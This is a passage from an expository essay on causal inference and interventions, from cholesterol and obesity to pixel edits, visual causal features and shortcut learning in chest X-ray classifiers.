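D1 seems the easiest to give up, and ordinary trials presumably do without it. A trial's protocol states in advance that tossing a coin and handing out pills accordingly counts as do(drug), and the researchers keep to that even if the results happen to match some other intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that protocols, background knowledge and conventions often implicitly determine which actions count as which interventions. The hospital could likewise specify its order in advance. It could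 also make it a condition that intensive care still holds 20% of the patients, as long as it doesn't then count the unchanged 20% as a success for the model.

Conventions are weaker in newer fields. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings or on a written set of principles, and researchers have not settled whether these are the same intervention. Scientists may also not be able to rely on shared conventions when a language model proposes the experiments and judges the results that humans report back.

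### Which cholesterol?

A more familiar version of the problem arises when one variable sums up several others. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses a simplified example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each can be low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. What happens to the risk of heart disease if doctors set everybody's total cholesterol to medium?

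If people reach medium cholesterol with high HDL and low LDL, their risk of heart disease is 10%. If they reach it with low HDL and high LDL, their risk is 80%. The risk in the whole population is 48%, so the same instruction could greatly lower the risk or greatly raise it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. The records don't settle which effect it would have. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, but that figure reflects how common the two combinations are among them.

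A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. The researchers' drug would produce one combination or some mixture of the two, and they would measure a single risk, with no sign that another drug could have given a very different one. Spirtes and Scheines think it better to report the whole range, put probabilities on the possible combinations, or answer "can't tell".

Whether a manipulation has an ambiguous effect depends on which outcome is measured. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 10%, 30% or 80%. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a *determinate* effect on heart disease, however doctors do it. But HDL also causes another illness, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it's high, so the same manipulation still has an ambiguous effect on that illness.

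Allowing for ambiguity also makes it harder to learn causes from data. In the original example, a method that assumes faithfulness can infer that total cholesterol has no effect on the other illness if manipulations are assumed to be unambiguous, but has to return "can't tell" if they might be ambiguous. The faithfulness assumption must also be modified, because its usual form implies that the effect on heart disease is never determinate.

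Jørgensen and colleagues rework the example to show how the circular policy would hide a model's errors. In their version, cholesterol and heart disease are continuous scores. Raising LDL by one unit raises the disease score by 2, and raising HDL by one unit lowers it by 1. A model fitted to the records, in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, predicts that the disease score rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in total cholesterol. This is correct if doctors raise LDL and HDL by half a unit each, and the circular policy would accept only such actions as interventions on total cholesterol. Under the policy where every changed variable counts, the model fails, and so does the one in which heart disease causes cholesterol. There may be no valid causal model of those two variables alone.

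### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued over a real case of this, the effect of obesity on mortality. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman claimed that studies of this effect don't specify which ways of changing body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) they are comparing. Different ways of reaching the same BMI may affect a person's risk of death differently. They argued that these studies therefore violate *consistency*, the condition that links what happened to people who had a certain BMI with what would happen if somebody gave them that BMI. Hernán still lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that aren't good scientific ones. He objects that nobody can use such an estimate, because scientists can't relate it to a mechanism and policy makers can't turn it into a programme. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke,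 Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) quotes this objection and disputes it.

Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), replied that this confuses a state with the means of producing it. Diet and exercise have side effects of their own, but do(obesity = x) refers to a minimal change, which he imagines "Lady Nature" making, that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact. Similarly, he argues, people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air.

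He also argues that knowing such effects is useful. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is a stable biological fact that carries over between countries, while the effect of advertising depends on the culture. If smoking had no effect on cancer, there would be no point in trying any anti-smoking policy to prevent cancer.

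Pearl is right that an effect can be well defined before anyone knows how to bring it about. Otherwise, a variable would become a cause only when someone invented a way to control it. As Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out, doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. Pearl adds that if an effect were well defined only when every way of changing the variable had the same results, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on anything.

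But the tyre is a favourable example, since the ride presumably depends on the pressure and not on how it came about. Spirtes and Scheines would call the effect determinate. In their main example, by contrast, even nature can't set total cholesterol to medium without setting a particular combination of LDL and HDL, and the combination makes a difference of 70 percentage points. Pearl concedes something close to this when he calls BMI a coarse proxy and says that obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. The effect of the full list may be well defined, but that doesn't make the effect of BMI well defined, and BMI is what many of the studies measured.

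Hernán and Taubman therefore seem to be right about BMI, unless its effect turns out to be determinate. They seem to be wrong if their claim is that a cause must be something people can manipulate. VanderWeele (2018) takes a position between the two sides, on which a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the new value, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together fix the outcome, or at least its probabilities. Ambiguity comes from not specifying enough of that state. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, but the specification may have to be very long.

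Pearl's reply also doesn't solve the problem of testing. A "minimal" change has to be minimal by some measure, and Jørgensen and colleagues object that if the causal model supplies the measure, the definition is circular again. Lady Nature's experiment gives do(obesity = x) a meaning inside a model, but a study of real dieters tests the model only if somebody can tell, without looking at the death rate, how closely the diet matches that intervention.

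Experiments can partly test whether weight loss has the same effect on health however it is achieved. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount in every group, the weight loss itself is the likely reason. If it doesn't, "the effect of weight loss" needs to be split into separate effects. The claim could fail this test, though passing it would not prove that an untried treatment would have the same effect.

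### Certifying where rival models agree

Even when everyone agrees on which actions carry out which interventions, several models may fit the same observations but give different answers about interventions, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a minimum on the resulting error. Suppose two models fit the data equally well but disagree on 20% of the permitted interventions. Either could be true, and any model a learner chooses must disagree with at least one of them on 10% or more of the permitted interventions. The worst-case expected error is therefore at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit the data equally well, and more observations of the same kind may never reduce it.

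However, finding the true model isn't always necessary. The two hospital models described earlier predict different effects for moving patients into intensive care but the same effects for changing scanners, so a hospital that will only ever change scanners has no reason to choose between them.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built a procedure on this idea. It starts with every candidate model that fits the observations and a limit on the cost of an intervention, where the cost depends on how many variables the intervention moves away from their observed values. Then it repeats these steps:

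1. Find a permitted intervention within the limit on which at least two of the remaining candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that gave the wrong answer.

The procedure stops when no permitted intervention within the limit can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the initial candidates included the true system and the experimental results are exact, the true system is never discarded. Every remaining candidate therefore makes the same predictions as the true system for all permitted interventions within the limit, including those nobody ran. The remaining candidates may still have different graphs and make different predictions for anything beyond the limit. With noisy data, the method has to keep some candidates that fit slightly less well, so that it's unlikely to discard the true one.

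The researchers tested this on image classifiers that read pictures of three digits, in which ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as labels based on colour do. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to certify which features a network was responding to.

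The certificate holds only if the intervention that the procedure selected was carried out. Software can set a value inside a computer exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception to their general worry. In a hospital, the answer in step 2 comes from an action, and someone who counts that action as the selected intervention only when the answer fits their preferred model will never have to discard the model.

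The other condition, that the true model is among the candidates, can fail without warning. In some of the networks, the calculation bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on, and certificates that covered interventions on that unit could then be worthless. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these certificates but missed the other 31%.

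## What it means for pixels to have an effect

Software can set any pixel of a stored X-ray to an exact value, whereas a doctor can't set a patient's total cholesterol so precisely. This makes images easy to intervene on, but it is harder to say what the pixels might affect. Pneumonia leaves a shadow on an X-ray that radiologists call an *opacity*. Removing it from the image doesn't cure the patient, but it could easily change a radiologist's report or a classifier's output.

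### Which way a prediction runs

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, sort prediction problems by causal direction. *Causal prediction* goes from a cause to its effect. The reverse, *anticausal prediction*, is very common in machine learning. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 moves a pen accordingly, and the movement produces the image, so a program that recognises handwritten digits infers the intention from the image.

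Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process that turns a cause into its effect, P(effect | cause), carries no information about how common the cause is, so either can change while the other stays the same. The direction matters because this independence usually fails in reverse. P(cause | effect) depends on both the process and how common the cause is.

For example, suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients have a visible opacity, and so do 10% of other patients. In the hospital from the earlier sections, where 14% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with an opacity has a 57% chance of having pneumonia. In a screening clinic where only 1% have pneumonia, the chance is 7%. The disease produces opacities in the same way in both places, but the probability of pneumonia given an opacity is different.

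Now suppose the target is the label a radiologist writes after looking only at the film. The image then causes the label, and there is no reason for her rule to change with the mix of patients. If she calls a film pneumonia in the hospital, she would also call it pneumonia in the clinic.

Researchers can partly check the assumption about mechanisms using *semi-supervised learning*, which supplements a small set of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. If the inputs cause the labels, the unlabelled examples should not help a model learn the rule from input to label, because they only show how common each kind of input is. If the labels cause the inputs, the unlabelled examples might help.

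Schölkopf and colleagues took published results on predicting numerical quantities and sorted the datasets by causal direction before analysing them. Unlabelled examples reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value possible in this test with seven datasets). On nine causal datasets there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). This fits the hypothesis, but the sorting relied on judgement, and a high p-value on nine datasets doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

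*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests a simple test of causal direction: if editing an image beforehand could have changed its annotation, the image causes the annotation. A dermatologist who labels pictures of moles "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" might have given an edited picture a different label, so predicting her labels from the pictures is causal. Editing a picture would not have changed a laboratory's biopsy result. That result stands in for the cancer, which causes the mole's appearance, so predicting it is anticausal, even from the same pictures.

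By the same test, predicting the outlines that doctors draw around tumours is causal. A program trained on these outlines learns to imitate the doctors, which isn't quite the same as finding the tumour's true edge.

Chest X-ray labels can be harder to classify. Researchers often extract them from radiology reports, and the radiologist may have relied on a blood test as well as the film. The disease then affects the label through both the film and the blood test. Castro and colleagues also consider whether an expert's labels could stand in for the disease if they nearly always matched the biopsy. By the editing test, it seems clear that they could not, because a convincingly edited film would mislead even an excellent expert. But treating the labels as the disease may do no harm if the goal is only to predict disease from unedited films. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single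 correct answer, and ask researchers to state their assumptions.

Some predictions use both the causes and the effects of what is being predicted. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) give the example of predicting a disease from risk factors and symptoms. A chest X-ray can show both, such as old damage from smoking next to a new opacity. But the X-ray only displays the damage, so painting it out of the image wouldn't lower the patient's risk of pneumonia.

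### Three targets for one edit

A *pixel edit* is a change to the stored image that leaves the patient unchanged. Its effect depends on which of at least three targets one has in mind:

| Target | Effect of painting out an opacity | Causal features of this target |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient had pneumonia when staff took the film | None | Nothing in the image |
| The label a radiologist would give the film | Probably a change | Whatever the radiologist responds to |
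| The classifier's output | Depends on the classifier | Whatever the classifier responds to |

(A painted opacity could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics, and so affect the patient's health next week. It can't affect whether she was already ill.)

The common advice to use only causal features therefore doesn't help until someone specifies the target. Pneumonia, for example, causes opacities. It can also fill the space around the lung with infected fluid, which doctors remove through a chest drain, so the opacity and the drain are both effects of the disease.

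The advice to use only causal features has different consequences depending on the target. If the target is the disease, the classifier would have to ignore the film, because nothing in the film causes the disease. If the target is the classifier's own output, every feature it uses is causal, including the drain, so any classifier follows the advice. If the target is the radiologist's label, the opacity is a causal feature, and so is the drain if radiologists take it as a hint, so following the advice amounts to imitating radiologists.

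### Visual causes

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines what it means for something in an image to cause a behaviour, such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron. The paper assumes that the behaviour, T, comes after the image and that nothing in the image represents T. Without these assumptions, T might itself have caused something in the image.

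Pneumonia violates both conditions, because it comes before the film and the film shows signs of it. A radiologist's diagnosis satisfies them, as long as nobody has marked it on the film, and so does a classifier's output. Chalupka and colleagues make the same distinction with a barometer, where moving the needle doesn't change the weather but seeing it may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

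In their model, hidden causes produce the image, and the image then influences T. Some of the hidden causes may also influence T by a route outside the image, which makes them confounders. A *visual manipulation*, written man(I = i), replaces the image with image i and leaves the hidden causes unchanged. Compare the probability of T for an image that somebody merely sees with its probability for the same image when somebody has put it there, where h ranges over the states of the hidden confounders:

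P(T | I = i) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) · P(h | i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) · P(h)

As with back-door adjustment, only the weights differ, because an image is evidence about its hidden causes when it arose naturally but not when somebody made it.

Their main example uses pictures that can contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. One hidden cause adds the vertical bar and also makes T more likely by a route that doesn't involve the bar. A second hidden cause adds the horizontal bar, and the bar itself makes T more likely.

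For an X-ray version, let T be a radiologist's verdict of pneumonia and let the horizontal bar be an opacity. The confounder is that the patient is in intensive care, which the radiologist knows from the request form. The vertical bar is the word "PORTABLE", which staff print on films from intensive care and which the radiologist ignores. (Real opacities are presumably more common in intensive care, but the example leaves this out.)

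Suppose that the probability of T is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.4 with only the hidden confounder, 0.5 with only the horizontal bar and 0.9 with both. The confounder is a fair coin, and a vertical bar appears exactly when it is on. These invented numbers give:

| Image | Probability of T if the image arose naturally | Probability of T if somebody made the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
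| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.70 |

A natural picture with no bars shows that the confounder is off, so the probability of T is 0.1. If somebody makes a picture with no bars, the confounder is still on half the time, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. If they make one with a horizontal bar, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. So adding a vertical bar to an empty picture changes the prediction from 0.1 to 0.4 but does not affect T.

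The *observational partition* groups images that give the same probability of T when they arise naturally, and here it has four classes. The *causal partition* groups images that give the same probability of T when somebody makes them, and it has two. The *visual cause* of T is the variable that identifies an image's causal class, which here is the presence of a horizontal bar. The *spurious correlate* distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class, and here it is the presence of a vertical bar. Both are macro-variables, meaning high-level quantities computed from many pixels. Together they contain all the information in the image about T.

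Now suppose a classifier learns to predict the radiologist's verdicts perfectly. It returns 0.1 for an empty picture and 0.4 for one with a vertical bar, whether the bar is natural or somebody added it. The vertical bar is therefore a cause of the classifier's output, although it is only a spurious correlate of the radiologist's verdict. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) explain why this holds generally in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. The pixels completely determine the output, so no hidden cause can influence it except through them, and the observational and causal partitions are the same for a classifier.

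The visual cause can't always be separated from a spurious correlate. Chalupka and colleagues describe images that are entirely black or entirely white, with a hidden cause that influences both the colour and T. Take the same four probabilities, with white in place of the horizontal bar, and let the image be white 90% of the time when the hidden cause is on and 10% of the time when it's off. The probability of T is then 0.86 for a natural white image but 0.70 for one that somebody has painted white. The two observational classes are the same as the two causal classes, so there is nothing left for a spurious correlate to distinguish. Colour is the visual cause, but its correlation with T overstates its effect.

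### The coarsening theorem

In principle, finding the causal partition means testing every possible image, and there are 2^100 black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. The *Causal Coarsening Theorem* is meant to make the task manageable. According to the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a *coarsening* of the observational one, so it may merge observational classes but never splits one. Researchers can then find the observational classes from ordinary data and run one experiment for each. In the bar example, four experiments would be enough.

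There are exceptions. Suppose the hidden confounder alone gives T a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4. T then has probability 0.5 both for natural images with only a vertical bar and for those with only a horizontal bar, so they belong to the same observational class. But their effects are 0.30 and 0.70, so a researcher who tested one image and assumed the whole class had the same effect would be badly wrong about the images with the other bar.

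"Almost always" means, much as in the causal hierarchy theorem, that the exceptions take up zero volume in a space of possible probability distributions. The 2014 paper defines that space by fixing the observational partition and considering all the distributions that produce it, which seems backwards. If images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar must share a class, then their effects differ for almost any choice of the remaining numbers, which makes the exception the typical case.

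*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) gives a version, from a 2017 paper by Chalupka and colleagues, that avoids this problem. This version instead holds fixed the causal partition and a grouping of images that the hidden causes are equally likely to produce. The two kinds of image then share an observational class only by an exact coincidence.

However, Kinney and Watson (2020) point out in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that zero volume is reassuring only if one accepts volume as the measure of what is likely. Near-coincidences also matter in practice. If the two probabilities were 0.49 and 0.50, a modest dataset could not distinguish them, and the researcher would make the same mistake.

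Requiring *exactly* equal effects causes other difficulties. In an example from Kinney and Watson, the probability of dying before 50 is 2.6% for people who smoke Marlboro and 2.4% for people who smoke other brands. The method keeps the two groups apart, although for most purposes they could be treated as a single group of smokers. When it groups outcomes, it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because in the example the two outcomes have the same probability as each other, whatever a person smokes. Kinney and Watson propose grouping by what matters to the people who will use the results, which requires information that the probabilities don't contain.

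Huang and colleagues add that if every state has its own effect, every state gets its own class. An X-ray classifier that returns a probability with many decimal places comes close to this, so the "visual cause" of its output would be little more than a relabeling of the output. Huang and colleagues show that approximate partitions always exist, but someone has to decide how much error to allow.

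Chalupka and colleagues also trained networks to change an image's causal class while altering the image as little as possible. In a version of the bar example, almost 40% of the changes at first failed to have the intended effect. They then repeatedly tested the altered images and retrained the network on the results. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave the vertical ones alone.

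In another experiment, Chalupka and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST and asked online workers which digits they saw. The researchers regard MNIST's labels as effects of the images, because people assigned the labels after looking at the images. Schölkopf and colleagues regard the class of a handwritten digit as a cause of its image. Both are right, because the first group means the digit a reader reports and the second means the digit the writer intended.

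### Pixels make up a feature

A horizontal bar in these pictures is a complete row of black pixels. The pixels constitute the bar, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it. Chalupka and colleagues explain that it must be possible, at least to some extent, to manipulate a cause and its effect independently, but nobody can add or remove a bar without changing any pixels. Listing the pixels and the bar as separate causes of the same verdict would also be double counting.

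An intervention on a feature has to be made by editing pixels. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on the visual cause as a change to an image that gives the visual cause the desired value and leaves the spurious correlate unchanged. An image with that combination of values may not exist. For example, if the visual cause is average brightness and the spurious correlate is the presence of a certain shape, both depend on the same pixels, so some combinations may be impossible.

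The effect of a single pixel reveals little about a feature. In an empty ten-by-ten picture, blackening any one pixel has no effect on T, because one pixel doesn't make a bar. Blackening all ten pixels in a row raises the probability of T by 0.45. In a picture with one complete bar, whitening any one of the bar's ten pixels lowers the probability by 0.45. The one-pixel effects for that row add up to zero in the empty picture and −4.5 in the picture with the bar, but a probability can't fall by more than 1.

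Maps that assign importance to regions of an image also may not show which feature in a region affected the model's output. Sani and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for making such maps, to a pneumonia classifier, and both highlighted large parts of the lungs. A collapsed lung and fluid around the lung can affect the same part of the chest, so the classifier could be responding to either one when that part is highlighted.

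Features that people can name are easier to interpret, but there are usually many ways to change them. Spirtes and Scheines found this ambiguity in total cholesterol, and *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes it for aggregates in general. Someone could remove an opacity by painting it black, blurring it or filling the area with texture from a healthy lung. All three edits hide the opacity, but a classifier might respond quite differently to a black patch, which it has never seen in training, than to healthy-looking lung.

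Sani and colleagues describe a case where Google's image-labelling service returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. After someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the service returned "monocular". The edit clearly changed the output, which is good reason to suspect that skin colour affects it. But the crude recolouring also changed texture and edges, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour.

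The causal classes in Chalupka and colleagues' theory avoid this ambiguity because all the images in a class have, by definition, the same effect. But a class may not correspond to anything radiologists have a word for. Sani and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for ways to extract features automatically. A network can make the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's output, but the difference between the original and the changed image may have no recognisable meaning.

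### Explaining a classifier with named features

Sani and colleagues therefore start with features that people have named, such as "fluid around the lung", and try to discover which of them influence a classifier's output. Nothing confounds the complete image and the output, but the named features cover only part of the image. A named feature may occur alongside an unnamed one that the classifier uses, and it will then correlate with the output without affecting it.

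They use an existing algorithm called FCI, which searches for causal graphs that fit observational data and allows for unmeasured common causes. It begins by joining every pair of variables. Then it removes the link between any two variables that turn out to be independent, either on their own or once it takes some of the others into account. From the pattern of independence it works out what it can about the remaining links. Sani and colleagues tell it only that the output can't cause the features. A link between a feature and the output can then have one of three meanings:

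- The feature is a cause of the output.
- The feature and the output share an unmeasured cause, and the feature doesn't affect the output.
- The feature may be a cause, but the algorithm can't rule out an unmeasured common cause.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial pictures containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a simulated response more likely. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles correlated with the response without affecting it. A network trained on the pictures predicted the response correctly 81% of the time. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as a careless expert might. In FCI's result, vertical bars were a possible cause of the network's output, and rectangles were associated with it only through something unmeasured.

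This is the right answer according to the rules that generated the responses, but those rules describe the simulated behaviour, not the network. The paper doesn't report the more direct check of adding rectangles to the pictures and rerunning the network.

The X-ray experiment used 120 films that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and 119 whose reports contained no findings. A network trained on most of them classified about 75% of the held-out films correctly. The features were seven findings extracted from the radiology reports. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 100 resampled versions of the data, and three findings consistently appeared as causes or possible causes of the network's output: fluid around the lung (*effusion*), partial collapse of the lung (*atelectasis*) and abnormal material in the lung tissue (*infiltration*). They call this reassuring because all three are clinically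 relevant to pneumonia.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The comparison films were selected because their reports contained no findings, so none of them had any of the seven features. Suppose the network had identified pneumonia patients by a portable-scanner label rather than by their lungs. Its output would still have correlated with effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, because only the pneumonia patients had any of these. FCI can sometimes detect a hidden common cause of this kind, but in some of the resampled datasets it did not rule one out. The list of features also left out the scanner, although Sani and colleagues suggest such information could be useful.

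The method needs only a classifier's predictions, so an outsider could use it to audit a commercial product. Someone who can run the classifier on new images can test it more directly by adding an effusion to a film and seeing whether the output changes. Sani and colleagues think this could validate their results, if the edited film looks physiologically realistic and differs from the original only in the effusion and its consequences.

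## What chest X-ray classifiers were found to rely on

In the best-known studies of chest X-ray classifiers, some researchers sorted ordinary films into groups and compared the scores, and others changed the mix of films used for training. Few edited a film to see whether the output changed. People describing any of these studies tend to say that a classifier "relies on" something it shouldn't, but the designs don't support the same causal claim.

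### Recognising the hospital

Pneumonia is far more common in films from some hospitals than from others, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a film came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 films from three American hospital systems. The share of films labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana.

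A neural network trained on chest X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. But its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as for networks trained at one hospital alone. The combined AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of those pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

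On films from Indiana, the network's AUC fell to 0.815 because its score on the pooled films had been inflated, not because it had become worse at finding pneumonia. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals scored lower on the Indiana films (0.725 and 0.756), although this comparison is uncertain because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the training data. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the split between the hospitals differed:

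| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Because the researchers set the split themselves, they can say that it caused the higher scores in the middle column. The Indiana scores seem to fall as the split becomes more lopsided, but the confidence intervals for the top row and the balanced row overlap.

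The experiment doesn't identify which marks of the hospital the networks used. There were plenty available. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. (The metal token that Bell and Wang gave as an example of a spurious pattern turned up in heat maps of this network, not of the pneumonia classifier.)

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network distinguished portable films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

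### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied an existing classifier on unaltered films from ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every test-set film of a collapsed lung for a visible drain and found one in 80% of them. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, a difference hidden by the overall AUC of 0.87.

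This finding is serious whatever the explanation, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. But comparing drained and undrained cases can't show whether the drain itself raises the classifier's output, because the collapse may also be harder to see in one group than in the other. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, which may make the undrained cases harder, but a drained lung may already have re-expanded, which would make the drained cases harder.

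Films of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung would help, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that ChestX-ray14 has no drain annotations for patients without a collapse. That study used another collection, CheXpert, to investigate why classifiers detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. Drains were not equally common in men and women. The performance gap was significant with the natural mix of films (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. This is better evidence than a comparison of subgroups because the researchers changed the data, but a gap that isn't significant may still exist, and balancing the drains also changes which patients are in the data.

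### Swapping the text on COVID-19 films

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and in some training sets they all came from one collection while all the other X-rays came from another. A classifier could then label every X-ray correctly by recognising which collection it came from. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) examined a similar problem, with 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonias from before the pandemic. A classifier could tell these two groups apart by anything that had changed between the two periods, such as the equipment.

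Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington recreated the published detectors and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. Accuracy fell by half, according to the university's Allen School (2021). It fell similarly for models trained on X-rays from a single region, although the researchers had expected those models to be safer.

A drop like this suggests a shortcut, but it could also come from milder cases or different labelling in the new hospitals. So the researchers paired X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19, swapped the text between the two images in each pair, and ran the classifiers again. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the models' performance depended on the text.

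This intervention on the pixels changed the writing in each film but left the lungs the same, so any change in the output must come from the writing or from traces of the editing. This is evidence that the writing affects the classifier's output, but not that the lungs have no effect. The team also used generative networks to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative, and the altered films usually fooled the classifiers. A generative network can change many things at once, so it's harder to tell which change mattered.

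### Race, beer and refried beans

Researchers have also studied what *can* be predicted from an X-ray, as distinct from what a diagnostic classifier uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from other hospitals, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally believe that race cannot be predicted from an X-ray.

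The team then tested possible explanations for the result. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels to hide bone density made little difference to performance. In most cases, a network trained on one ninth of the image did almost as well as one trained on all of it.

*Reading Race*, a 2021 preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, includes an experiment that bears more directly on diagnosis. The researchers froze all but the final layer of a network trained to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race. Its AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The frozen layers had been trained without racial labels, yet their features carried information about race. It doesn't follow that the network's diagnoses depended on that information. A doctor's notes might let a stranger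 guess the patient's age even if age played no part in the diagnosis.

Researchers dispute where the information about race comes from. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of it to how staff take the X-rays, and reports that reducing the influence of these factors makes the classifiers' underdiagnosis less unequal. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues use more than half a million heart ultrasound videos to argue that such predictions depend on other variables. Gichoya and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection, reporting that their networks still worked when all the training X-rays came from one type of equipment or one hospital location.

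These findings may well be compatible, since scanner settings could explain some of the result and not the rest. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well several candidates predict race on their own, and they accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. The word "confounder" also makes the dispute harder to follow. If race influences where people get treated, and the hospital's machine influences the film, then the machine is a step on the causal path from race to the film, which causal theory calls a *mediator*, rather than a common cause of both.

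Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans, traits that nobody expects to find in an image. The AUCs were 0.73 and 0.63. The collection contained more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Medical Economics (2024). The researchers traced the predictions to several other variables. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they mention differences in equipment and marks of the clinic, and say that a network prevented from learning one such cue learned another.

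The networks presumably found real correlations. Drinking habits differ between men and women and between regions, and a knee X-ray can reveal something about both the patient's sex and the clinic. Someone who didn't know better might see an AUC of 0.73 and wrongly conclude that drinking beer changes the knee.

### Why a heat map is not enough

Many of these studies include *heat maps*, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. Zech and colleagues made theirs from the last layers of the network that identifies the hospital. These layers divide the X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and calculate how strongly various patterns are present in each square. The colour of a square shows the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its pattern's weight in the score for "NIH".

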